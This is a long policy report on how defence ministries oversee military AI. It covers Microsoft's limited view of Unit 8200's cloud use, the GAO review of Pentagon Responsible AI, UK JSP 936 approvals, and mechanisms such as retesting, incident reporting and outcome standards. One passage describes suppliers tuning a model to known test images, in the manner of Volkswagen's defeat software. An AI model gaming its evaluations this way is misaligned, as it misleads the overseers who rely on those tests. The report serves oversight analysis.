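Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company has tried to enforce that restriction without looking at the customer's data. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

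After the August report, Microsoft opened a new review. It relied on its own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not read the unit's files because it had promised its customers privacy. These records supported parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that the company could not access.

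A host's billing records reveal much less than the files would. The Guardian put the Israeli military data on the Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That space could also hold about 5 million hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second. A company that sees only how much storage a customer uses can't tell whether it is hosting a population's phone calls or drone footage of empty roads.

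More access would have helped Microsoft to enforce its terms, but few armed forces would let a host read their intelligence files. An independent auditor with the right clearances could check how a customer uses the service and report only whether that use has broken the terms. The customer would have to agree to this in advance, and a force conducting secret surveillance would have reason to refuse.

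Microsoft's decision had a limited effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to put the data in Amazon's cloud.

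## How defence ministries test and supervise their AI

Suppliers often can't see how an armed force uses their software, so the force has to check for itself that the software works. It does this through assurance, meaning the testing, review and monitoring that show a system works as claimed and that people use it as approved. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on responsible AI, describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision-makers know how much confidence to place in a system. A force may field an unsafe system if it does too little assurance, or go without a useful one if it waits for too much.

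*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, builds this argument from explicit claims. One claim might be that a program finds nine in ten rocket launchers in daylight images, and the evidence could include test results, the origin of the training images and cybersecurity reports. A claim this narrow also shows that nobody has tested the program at night.

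### What each kind of check can detect

Testing before fielding means running a system on cases for which the testers know the right answers. Approval means that a responsible official accepts the remaining risk. Monitoring means tracking how the system performs in use. In an independent audit, people from outside the programme check whether everyone else did their job.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses when a model changes |
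|---|---|---|
| Testing before fielding | Errors on the kinds of case the testers included | Errors that begin with a later update or a new enemy tactic |
| Approval | Missing evidence, and risks that nobody should accept | Any change that nobody brings back to the approver |
| Monitoring in use | A rise in errors, if someone establishes the right answers | Errors nobody discovers, such as launchers the software never flagged |
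| Independent audit | Skipped tests, poor records, and staff without enough time or authority | Anything that changed after the auditors gathered their evidence |

Suppliers usually release a fixed model and later replace it, so testers can examine each version before anyone relies on it. A model that learns during use is harder to check because it may change after passing its tests. Testers can rerun the same known images every day to see whether the model has become worse at its old task, but those images won't show how it handles a type of vehicle that is new to the area.

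Suppose an update to the launcher software doubles the share of wrong flags from 10% to 20%, and analysts can establish the truth about five flags a day. On the first day they would expect one error instead of half an error, a difference that could easily be chance. After 20 days they would have checked 100 flags and found about 20 errors instead of 10, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The force might use the worse version for nearly three weeks before monitoring gave a clear warning. A test on a few hundred stored images would probably have revealed the problem before release. If errors had instead increased because the enemy started using decoys, only monitoring could have revealed the change, because the stored images would contain no decoys.

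### The US review of responsible AI

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Defense Department's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. The department also expects this approach to speed up adoption because it believes people will use tools they trust.

The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its 2022 plan for applying them assigns 64 tasks. CDAO, the central AI office, issues guidance and oversees the work. The military services, defence agencies and other components carry it out and have to find their own staff and money for it.

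This division of labour makes sense because the Navy knows its own systems better than a central office does. But it works well only if components can learn from each other and the central office can tell which ones have fallen behind. The department set up the Responsible AI Working Council in May 2021 for that kind of coordination, but it stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

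Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had difficulty finding out about other components' practices. The council still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

By April 2026, almost four years after the plan, CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The tasks vary in difficulty, so that count doesn't show how much work remains. Naming a lead official for responsible AI, one of the first tasks that components completed, is much easier than monitoring every deployed model.

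The CDAO division responsible for the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) also reports the shortage in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the other posts during its restructuring. The department had reported 378 AI use cases, or 126 for each person in post, and officials believed the true total was higher. Components supervise their own systems, so the three staff don't have to review every case, but they have little time to help a component that runs into problems.

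GAO also surveyed five military services, three defence agencies and two commands about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of the answers.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the department's six Responsible AI "tenets", or priority areas | Four said their use case had none |
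| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

If nobody writes down, for instance, that an operator must be able to switch a system off, testers have no agreed standard to test it against, though the missing requirement doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying. Monitoring needs staff, data and someone to receive the warnings, so a component with a serious plan for it would probably know that it had one. At least two of the nine components that had or planned oversight bodies had taken no steps to set up oversight activities.

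GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the whole department, so they don't show that 40% of military AI lacks matching requirements. The survey also closed in August 2025, about four months before GenAI.mil went live, although the case summaries include information up to March 2026. A two-year audit can reveal that a council stopped meeting, but its findings on models that change every few months will be out of date.

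Two components described problems that extra staff alone would not solve. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, where many targeting systems run. The Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms in companies' proprietary models.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but in late October both recommendations were still open, with no completion date. The department had partly agreed to an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. It planned to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations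 on the AI workforce and on collaboration.

### CDAO's authority

There have been doubts about CDAO's role since soon after the office was created. The deputy secretary of defense wanted a directive setting out its duties by 1 June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Officials said the directive needed a lot of coordination and too few people were available to publish policies. The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that the delay had left other offices without a clear account of CDAO's responsibilities. The department has since issued the directive, which GAO cites in its 2026 review.

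In August 2025 the department made CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, said it signalled to the military that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that combining research with deployment would deliver AI faster.

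Both sides may be right, because the arrangement could get new tools to troops sooner and also leave CDAO with less authority to make the services do testing and paperwork they would rather avoid. The department previously tried a similar arrangement with the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps it adopt commercial technology. Senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the same under secretary had limited the unit's influence, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

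### Staff cuts at the test office

Another Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing, in which troops try out a weapon under realistic conditions. Its remit could include a drone that recognises tanks but would normally exclude an office chat assistant.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its workforce in May 2025. It had 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant, and kept only 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that made it harder to field the best systems quickly. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Even at $250,000 each, the 76 filled posts eliminated would have cost only $19 million a year, so most of the savings would have to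 come from elsewhere, such as support contracts.

Hegseth's argument has some merit, because duplicated reviews can delay equipment that troops need. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. The officers who assess particular weapons had to take on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know. Work stopped on a support contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure workspace it needed to handle classified information.

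The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025 and removed 90 after the order. The department had cancelled or merged some of the 90, and the office decided that the others no longer needed its oversight. If it added no new ones, 83 programmes remained for 30 civilian employees, or about 2.8 each, up from 1.6 before the cuts. These ratios are rough because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military personnel.

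The officers told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational tests. Their predictions may be too pessimistic because their colleagues lost their jobs, but few people are better placed to notice which tests no one is monitoring. The problem could be worse for AI, because a retrained model may need another operational test and the office now has fewer specialists to judge whether it does.

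### How purchasing rules treat human oversight

Officials make many decisions about testing and supervision before developers start building a system. The Pentagon buys software mainly through the Software Acquisition Pathway. In its planning phase, a programme team prepares documents such as a test strategy, and the execution phase follows with repeated rounds of building, testing and release. Lugo and Davis (2026) asked in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* whether the planning rules give teams enough direction to buy AI.

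They invented two programmes and traced each through the same rules, which are spread over about 20 documents. One was AI software that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. By comparing the two, they could separate problems specific to AI from rules that were vague for all software.

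The assessment covered rules on five subjects: testing, data, cybersecurity and traceability, long-term management, and human oversight. Rules were rated "explicit" if they gave a direct instruction, "partial" if they gave relevant guidance that was too general to follow consistently, and "absent" if they offered nothing useful. For the targeting software, only the rules on testing were rated explicit, and those on the other four subjects were rated partial. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner.

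The department's ethical principles and 2022 plan call for accountability, limits on use and human involvement. But the core rules of the pathway don't require an oversight plan, and before a programme enters the execution phase, no fixed review checks that operators can override the software. A manager could submit every required document and pass every review without anyone writing down when an operator should reject a recommendation.

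That omission matters little for the flight planner, because a reviewer can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. Someone using targeting software has to judge a recommendation that is only probably right, and recognise when conditions have changed too much to trust it. Both tasks require suitable displays, training and time, which are hard to add once engineers have finished the design.

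The rules also set no accuracy threshold below which a team must retrain a model or seek new approval. Lugo and Davis warn that teams may treat a substantially changed model as an ordinary software update. Their "partial" rating for long-term management may be generous, because it relies heavily on the White House purchasing guidance of April 2025. That guidance exempts national security systems, which would almost certainly include targeting software.

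One researcher with experience in defence purchasing assigned all the ratings, and another expert might have rated some of them differently. The study also examined written rules for invented programmes, so it can't show what real teams do. An experienced team could write its own oversight plan and decide in advance when to retrain the model. Lugo and Davis accept this but point out that a team has to know to ask for such things. They propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with mandatory sections on human oversight, data, and the conditions for retraining a model, going back to an earlier version or seeking new approval.

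### Britain's approval rules

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), specifies who must approve a British military AI project. It applies to all defence projects that include AI, so it covers targeting software on a headquarters server, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may not cover. Each project team must rate the ethical risk of its AI by the likelihood and severity of harm.

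| Ethical risk | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other defence organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness for decision support systems, whose main safeguard is often a human reviewer. Suppose a team would rate a targeting tool "severe" without human review but "moderate" if it assumes officers will catch the tool's mistakes. The decision then moves from the top of the ministry to the service that wants the tool, even though the officers may miss many of those mistakes. The ministry could prevent this by requiring teams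 to test the officers with planted errors before counting their review as a safeguard.

JSP 936 sets duties beyond the initial approval. Teams must use different data for training a model, for their own tests and for checks by a separate verification team, so that a model can't pass just because it was developed on the same data. They must reassess the ethical risk when a project changes materially. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, supported by evidence that others can audit.

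The ministry did not expect full compliance at once. A cover note calls the rules an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

By October 2025, 17 organisations within the UK Ministry of Defence had named a senior officer, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its progress as "formative" and acknowledged gaps in skills and data management. The senior officers don't test or certify systems, and local teams manage most risks. The ministry's report assesses organisations rather than individual systems, and it relies on what those organisations said about themselves. GAO's auditors, by contrast, came from outside the department they reviewed. The ministry's report is good evidence that the new posts exist, but much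 weaker evidence that the officers have changed or stopped a project.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936, but it relies on the text of JSP 936, so it can't establish how well teams follow it. Outsiders would also struggle to check the risk ratings. According to *Supporting Resources*, a guide produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't see how teams distinguish a severe risk from a moderate one, which determines who has to approve the software.

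## How rules can keep up with systems already in use

An official who approves a military AI system approves the version that testers examined, but suppliers can replace that version within weeks. Rules change more slowly. A defence ministry may take years to rewrite a directive, and states may take decades to agree on a treaty. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, stayed in force for more than ten years, from November 2012 to January 2023.

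The UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and their current mandate runs through 2028. Treaties can be quicker. Negotiators finished the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines about a year after Canada proposed it, because willing states left the forum where a single objection could block them. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Some rules don't need to change often. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target dates from 1977 and applies as well to the newest model as it did to aerial photographs. More specific parts go out of date, such as a definition that no longer fits the technology or test results for a model no longer in use. A software update can immediately invalidate test results, while an outdated definition may do little harm for a year.

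### Whether rules cost military advantage

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. The full argument for loosening the rules is roughly this:

1. A force with better AI than its enemy wins more battles and loses fewer of its own people.
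2. Commercial models improve so quickly that only a force that fields new versions promptly has the best AI.
3. Reviews delay fielding.
4. Competitors don't impose similar delays on themselves.
5. Falling behind does more harm than the reviews prevent.

Better AI clearly matters for shooting down drones, but much less for writing job descriptions. The newest model is not always the best one for a military task. Reviews do take time, though the memorandum includes no figures for how long. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most widely used AI tool, so it did not hold that tool back.

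The memorandum claims that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Outsiders can't easily check this. Carelessness is also not always an advantage, because a force gains nothing by fielding software early if that software shoots down the force's own aircraft.

The argument depends most on whether delay does more harm than the reviews prevent. Suppose software misidentifies 20 of the 100 vehicles it examines each day. A new version would probably misidentify 16, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden flaw would make it misidentify 40. If the force keeps the old version during a 60-day review, it can expect 1,200 errors. If it fields the new version immediately and nobody notices a flaw, it can expect 1,104 over the same 60 days. If it spends the first five days on a test that would reveal any flaw, and then fields whichever version is better,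 it can expect 1,002.

In this example, the critics are right that the 60-day review is the worst choice, but a short test is better than none. If the chance of a flaw were above one in six, though, even the 60-day review would be better than fielding the new version untested.

Supporters of rules argue that trusted systems spread faster. Testing and clear limits give commanders a reason to trust tools they would otherwise hesitate to use, so a force with good rules should end up using more AI. The Pentagon's approach to responsible AI relies on this argument. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an extensively tested adviser, which gives the argument some support.

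But people also adopt tools they have little reason to trust. GenAI.mil spread partly because the Navy ordered its commands to use it. The argument that trust speeds up adoption is therefore stronger for targeting software, whose advice an officer can refuse, than for an office assistant that staff are ordered to use. Trust is also useful only if the system deserves it. A certificate based on last year's model could both speed up adoption and make people less careful.

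### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Hegseth's strategy of 9 January told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. It ordered the "any lawful use" clause that led to the dispute with Anthropic, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. A safeguard's legal form therefore matters, because the board could waive one in a Pentagon policy but not one in an act of Congress.

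The June memorandum applied a similar approach to all the national security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which tied the use of AI to protecting human rights, privacy and safety. The June memorandum also rescinded "associated guidance", which appears to include a framework that prohibited using AI to remove human involvement in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

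The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is a little unfair, because the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, keeps commanders accountable and requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It also orders officials to produce standard testing methods within 120 days. But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a later president could rescind it as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's.

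The memorandum contains little on human control, and its public text mentions human oversight only when criticizing competitors. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who can stop a missile in flight meets that definition, and so might an official who corrects the software the day after the missile hits the wrong building.

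The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 2023 version was valid only for a limited period, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), but a distant expiry date puts little pressure on officials to revise a text early. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 update left the core of the directive unchanged.

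The deadline passed, and no rewritten directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have an internal draft, but the 2023 text remains the published policy. The department can move faster when it wants to. In early December it set deadlines for establishing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, two months after Hegseth proposed one (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

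Proposals also differ on what a rewrite should change. Just Security would update the directive's definitions without replacing them. CSIS would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring targeting software on a headquarters server under the directive, closing the largest gap in its coverage. It could also bring in so much software that the senior reviewers would have to approve systems they had no time to examine.

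### The Senate framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the main safeguards into law. On 10 June it finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. The section on autonomous weapons and military AI largely followed a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to Liang. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee evidently saw no conflict between safeguards and wide adoption.

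The draft kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gave it some content.

| What the committee's draft required | How it could fall short |
|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | An operator may watch a system without understanding it |
| A way to intervene or stop the system | The operator needs a working data link and enough time |
| Fail-safes that allow manual control | Operators who never practise may do it badly |
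| Adequate monitoring data for the people in control | Important readings can get lost among the rest |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | A learned model may have no readable reasoning to record |
| Compliance with the law of war, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy |
| Realistic testing against adversaries who adapt | The test office has lost most of its civilian staff, and the Pentagon proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds |
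| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | It can hold only what people notice and report |
| No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | AI could still help to choose nuclear targets |

The draft would also have written the directive's senior review into law. This may matter more than any new requirement, because the Pentagon could not then drop the review by rewriting its own policy. Another provision would have required the department to study how AI affects essential military skills, which would have provided evidence on whether analysts who rely on software lose the ability to check it.

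Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as from launch decisions. Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep lethal force under human authority went into the defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). S. 4697, a separate bill before the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive's definition uses "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", a drone that identifies vehicles by itself but waits for a person to fire could count as autonomous, so the bill could cover far more weapons than the directive.

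The House version was less demanding. It directed the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but left most of the decisions to the department. An earlier subcommittee draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, included that instruction alongside a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the same contrast on innovation generally, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid.

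Critics wanted more than either chamber offered. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the attention from Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors in October. The same month, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

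### The December bill

On 8 December the two chambers released new texts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) called its text "negotiated language" based on its own June draft and the bill that the House passed on 22 July. But Zengerle (2026), in *US Congress drops plan for closer Israel military ties*, described the two texts as rival versions. Both descriptions could be right if the negotiators had settled most of the bill but still disagreed on parts of it.

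Neither text was law on 9 December, so the Senate framework's requirements did not yet bind the Pentagon by statute. It is also unclear how many survived the negotiations. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has narrower AI provisions, including autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. Negotiators may still have kept the framework in another title, since the House's earlier instruction on autonomous weapons was outside the research and testing title.

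Congress has passed a defence bill for 65 years in a row, so some version will probably become law. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and lawmakers will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which could help a framework that two Democrats drafted.

Even a strong statute would need a way to adapt. The previous year's defence act created a committee to write policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Preparing early is sensible, but such a committee has to guess what future systems will do. Procedures that respond to changes as they happen don't depend on good predictions.

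### Approvals that expire

An approval with an end date lapses unless someone renews it, so a system that officials forget about loses its permission. American agencies have long limited the security authorisations for their computer systems, often to three years. The June memorandum uses the same method for suppliers. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and a waiver to keep such a company lasts at most a year.

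The method fails if renewal becomes routine. If each of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI use cases needed a new approval every year, officials would have to decide on three every two working days, and might start signing approvals without reading them. An approval can also expire during a battle, when commanders have a good case for an extension. If a supplier changes the model the day after a renewal, the end date offers no protection for the rest of the year.

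### Reviews that follow a change

Directive 3000.09 and Britain's rules for defence AI both require a new review after a substantial change. The hard part is deciding in advance what counts as substantial. The US Food and Drug Administration has a useful method, authorised by Congress in 2022, for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

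A military version might let engineers retrain launcher-spotting software on new images, as long as it performs as well as before on a fixed set of images of buses, ambulances and fuel tankers. Changing the software to look for people would require a full review.

Small changes can add up without triggering a review. Suppose an update needs review only if it raises the share of wrong flags by more than two percentage points over the previous version. Ten updates that each add one point could raise the share from 10% to 20% without a review. If testers instead compared each version with the one officials originally approved, the third update would require one.

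Reviewers also need to know when the software has changed. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract term to that effect would give reviewers the notice they need. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, had no doubt that the Anthropic dispute prompted the memorandum (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

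### Incident reports

Incident reporting collects accounts of failures and near misses so that others can avoid them. NASA has run a confidential system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, so it is easier for them to report a mistake to NASA than to the regulator.

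A near miss in a targeting cell might occur when an analyst notices, just before an attack, that a building listed as a barracks is now a clinic. One such report might look like a lucky catch, but ten would suggest that the database has a serious fault. The repository in the Senate committee's draft would have covered near misses as well as failures. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the phrase again in its public text.

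Military reporting has problems that aviation mostly avoids. An airliner crash is obvious, but a force may never learn that a truck it destroyed belonged to a farmer. Secrecy can prevent a unit from seeing reports by others that use the same software. Officers may also be reluctant to report a fatal mistake for fear of prosecution, but giving them full immunity would be hard to defend to the victims' families. Even a good report may be ignored if nobody is required to act on it. At Minab, an analyst had reportedly noted changes at the site years before the strike.

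### Policy sandboxes

A policy sandbox lets people try a new product under relaxed rules, with limits on who can use it and for how long, while officials learn which rules it needs. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. The Institute for Law & AI lists digital sandboxes among the notable provisions of America's fiscal 2026 defence act, and the June memorandum calls for a test range for national security AI. These are mainly for technical experiments, but they could also be used to test rules. For example, two groups of officers could check the same target files for planted errors, one with four minutes for each file and the other with 20 seconds. If the second group missed far more errors, the force would have evidence for a minimum review time.

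However, a test range can't reproduce the fear, fatigue and deception of war, so a rule that works there may fail in combat. Successful trials also tend to grow, and if thousands of people come to depend on a trial version, officials may find it easier to make it permanent than to switch it off for a proper review. A sandbox can relax a ministry's paperwork requirements but not the law of war, so it shouldn't include real strikes.

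### Standards set by outcome

An outcome standard specifies a result and leaves the method open. For example, a force might require that no more than one flag in ten is wrong, measured every month under current conditions, instead of telling a supplier which images to train on. This rule would still apply if the supplier replaced the whole model. The monthly measurements would also show if an enemy's new decoys were causing more wrong flags.

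Car emissions limits work this way, but manufacturers can cheat the tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected an official test and reduced pollution only during it. A supplier that knows which images a force uses for testing could likewise tune its model to them, so testers should keep the images secret and replace them often.

Outcomes are harder to measure in war than on a test track, because analysts have to establish what the flagged vehicles were, and a judgement such as proportionality can't be measured. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a kind of outcome standard, but without a measure, almost any arrangement meets it. A force could make the standard testable by requiring that reviewers catch, say, nine in ten planted errors.

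### Using the mechanisms together

Suppose officials approve launcher-spotting software in March for six months, with a limit of one wrong flag in ten. In April the supplier sends an update, and the required retest shows that the software now confuses launchers with fuel tankers. Engineers fix it. In June the enemy starts to use decoys. This doesn't trigger a retest because no one has changed the model, but the monthly count shows that more than one flag in ten is wrong. In July an analyst reports almost approving an attack on a school bus, a type of vehicle missing from the test images. By September the official who approved the software has moved to another job, but the approval's end date forces a successor to review the software.

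No single mechanism would have caught all of these problems, but running all of the mechanisms takes testers, analysts and officials with time to read reports. The Pentagon division responsible for responsible AI had three people in February. A force with few staff should probably start by retesting systems after updates, because it can automate much of that work and do it before anyone relies on the new version.

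### NATO, REAIM and the General Assembly

Several international texts on military AI already exist. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 but kept the principles.

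The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023. Governments endorsed a general call to action there, a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, and a third document in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these systems and asked states and organisations for their views. The Red Cross submitted 16 recommendations in reply.

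| Text | Binding force | Who has accepted it | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles | A political commitment | All 32 allies | Adopted in 2021 and kept in the 2024 strategy |
| REAIM documents | A political commitment | About 60 states in 2023 and in 2024, and 35 of the 85 present in 2026 | A new document about every year and a half |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | A recommendation | 159 states voted for the first | A follow-up after one year |
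| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | The United States | 2012 and 2023, with yearly reviews now ordered |
| Additional Protocol I | Binding treaty law | More than 170 states | Rules on attacks unchanged since 1977 |

States revise the non-binding texts most often because a new declaration is easier to agree on when nobody has to change a law or submit to an inspection. But frequent revision hasn't kept every government's support. China endorsed the document in The Hague but not the one in Seoul, and neither China nor the United States signed in A Coruña.

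A government's political commitments can also fail to influence what it does in other forums. The United States accepted NATO's principles on reliability, explainability and traceability in 2021. Five years later it was among the states that insisted on weakening the UN expert report on autonomous weapons, and the report lost its references to all three principles.

Because NATO buys software, it can give its principles practical force through its contracts, without a treaty. It could require the supplier of a system such as Maven to show how an officer can trace a recommendation to its sources, and refuse to pay if the system fails this test. It could then tighten the requirement each time it renewed the contract.
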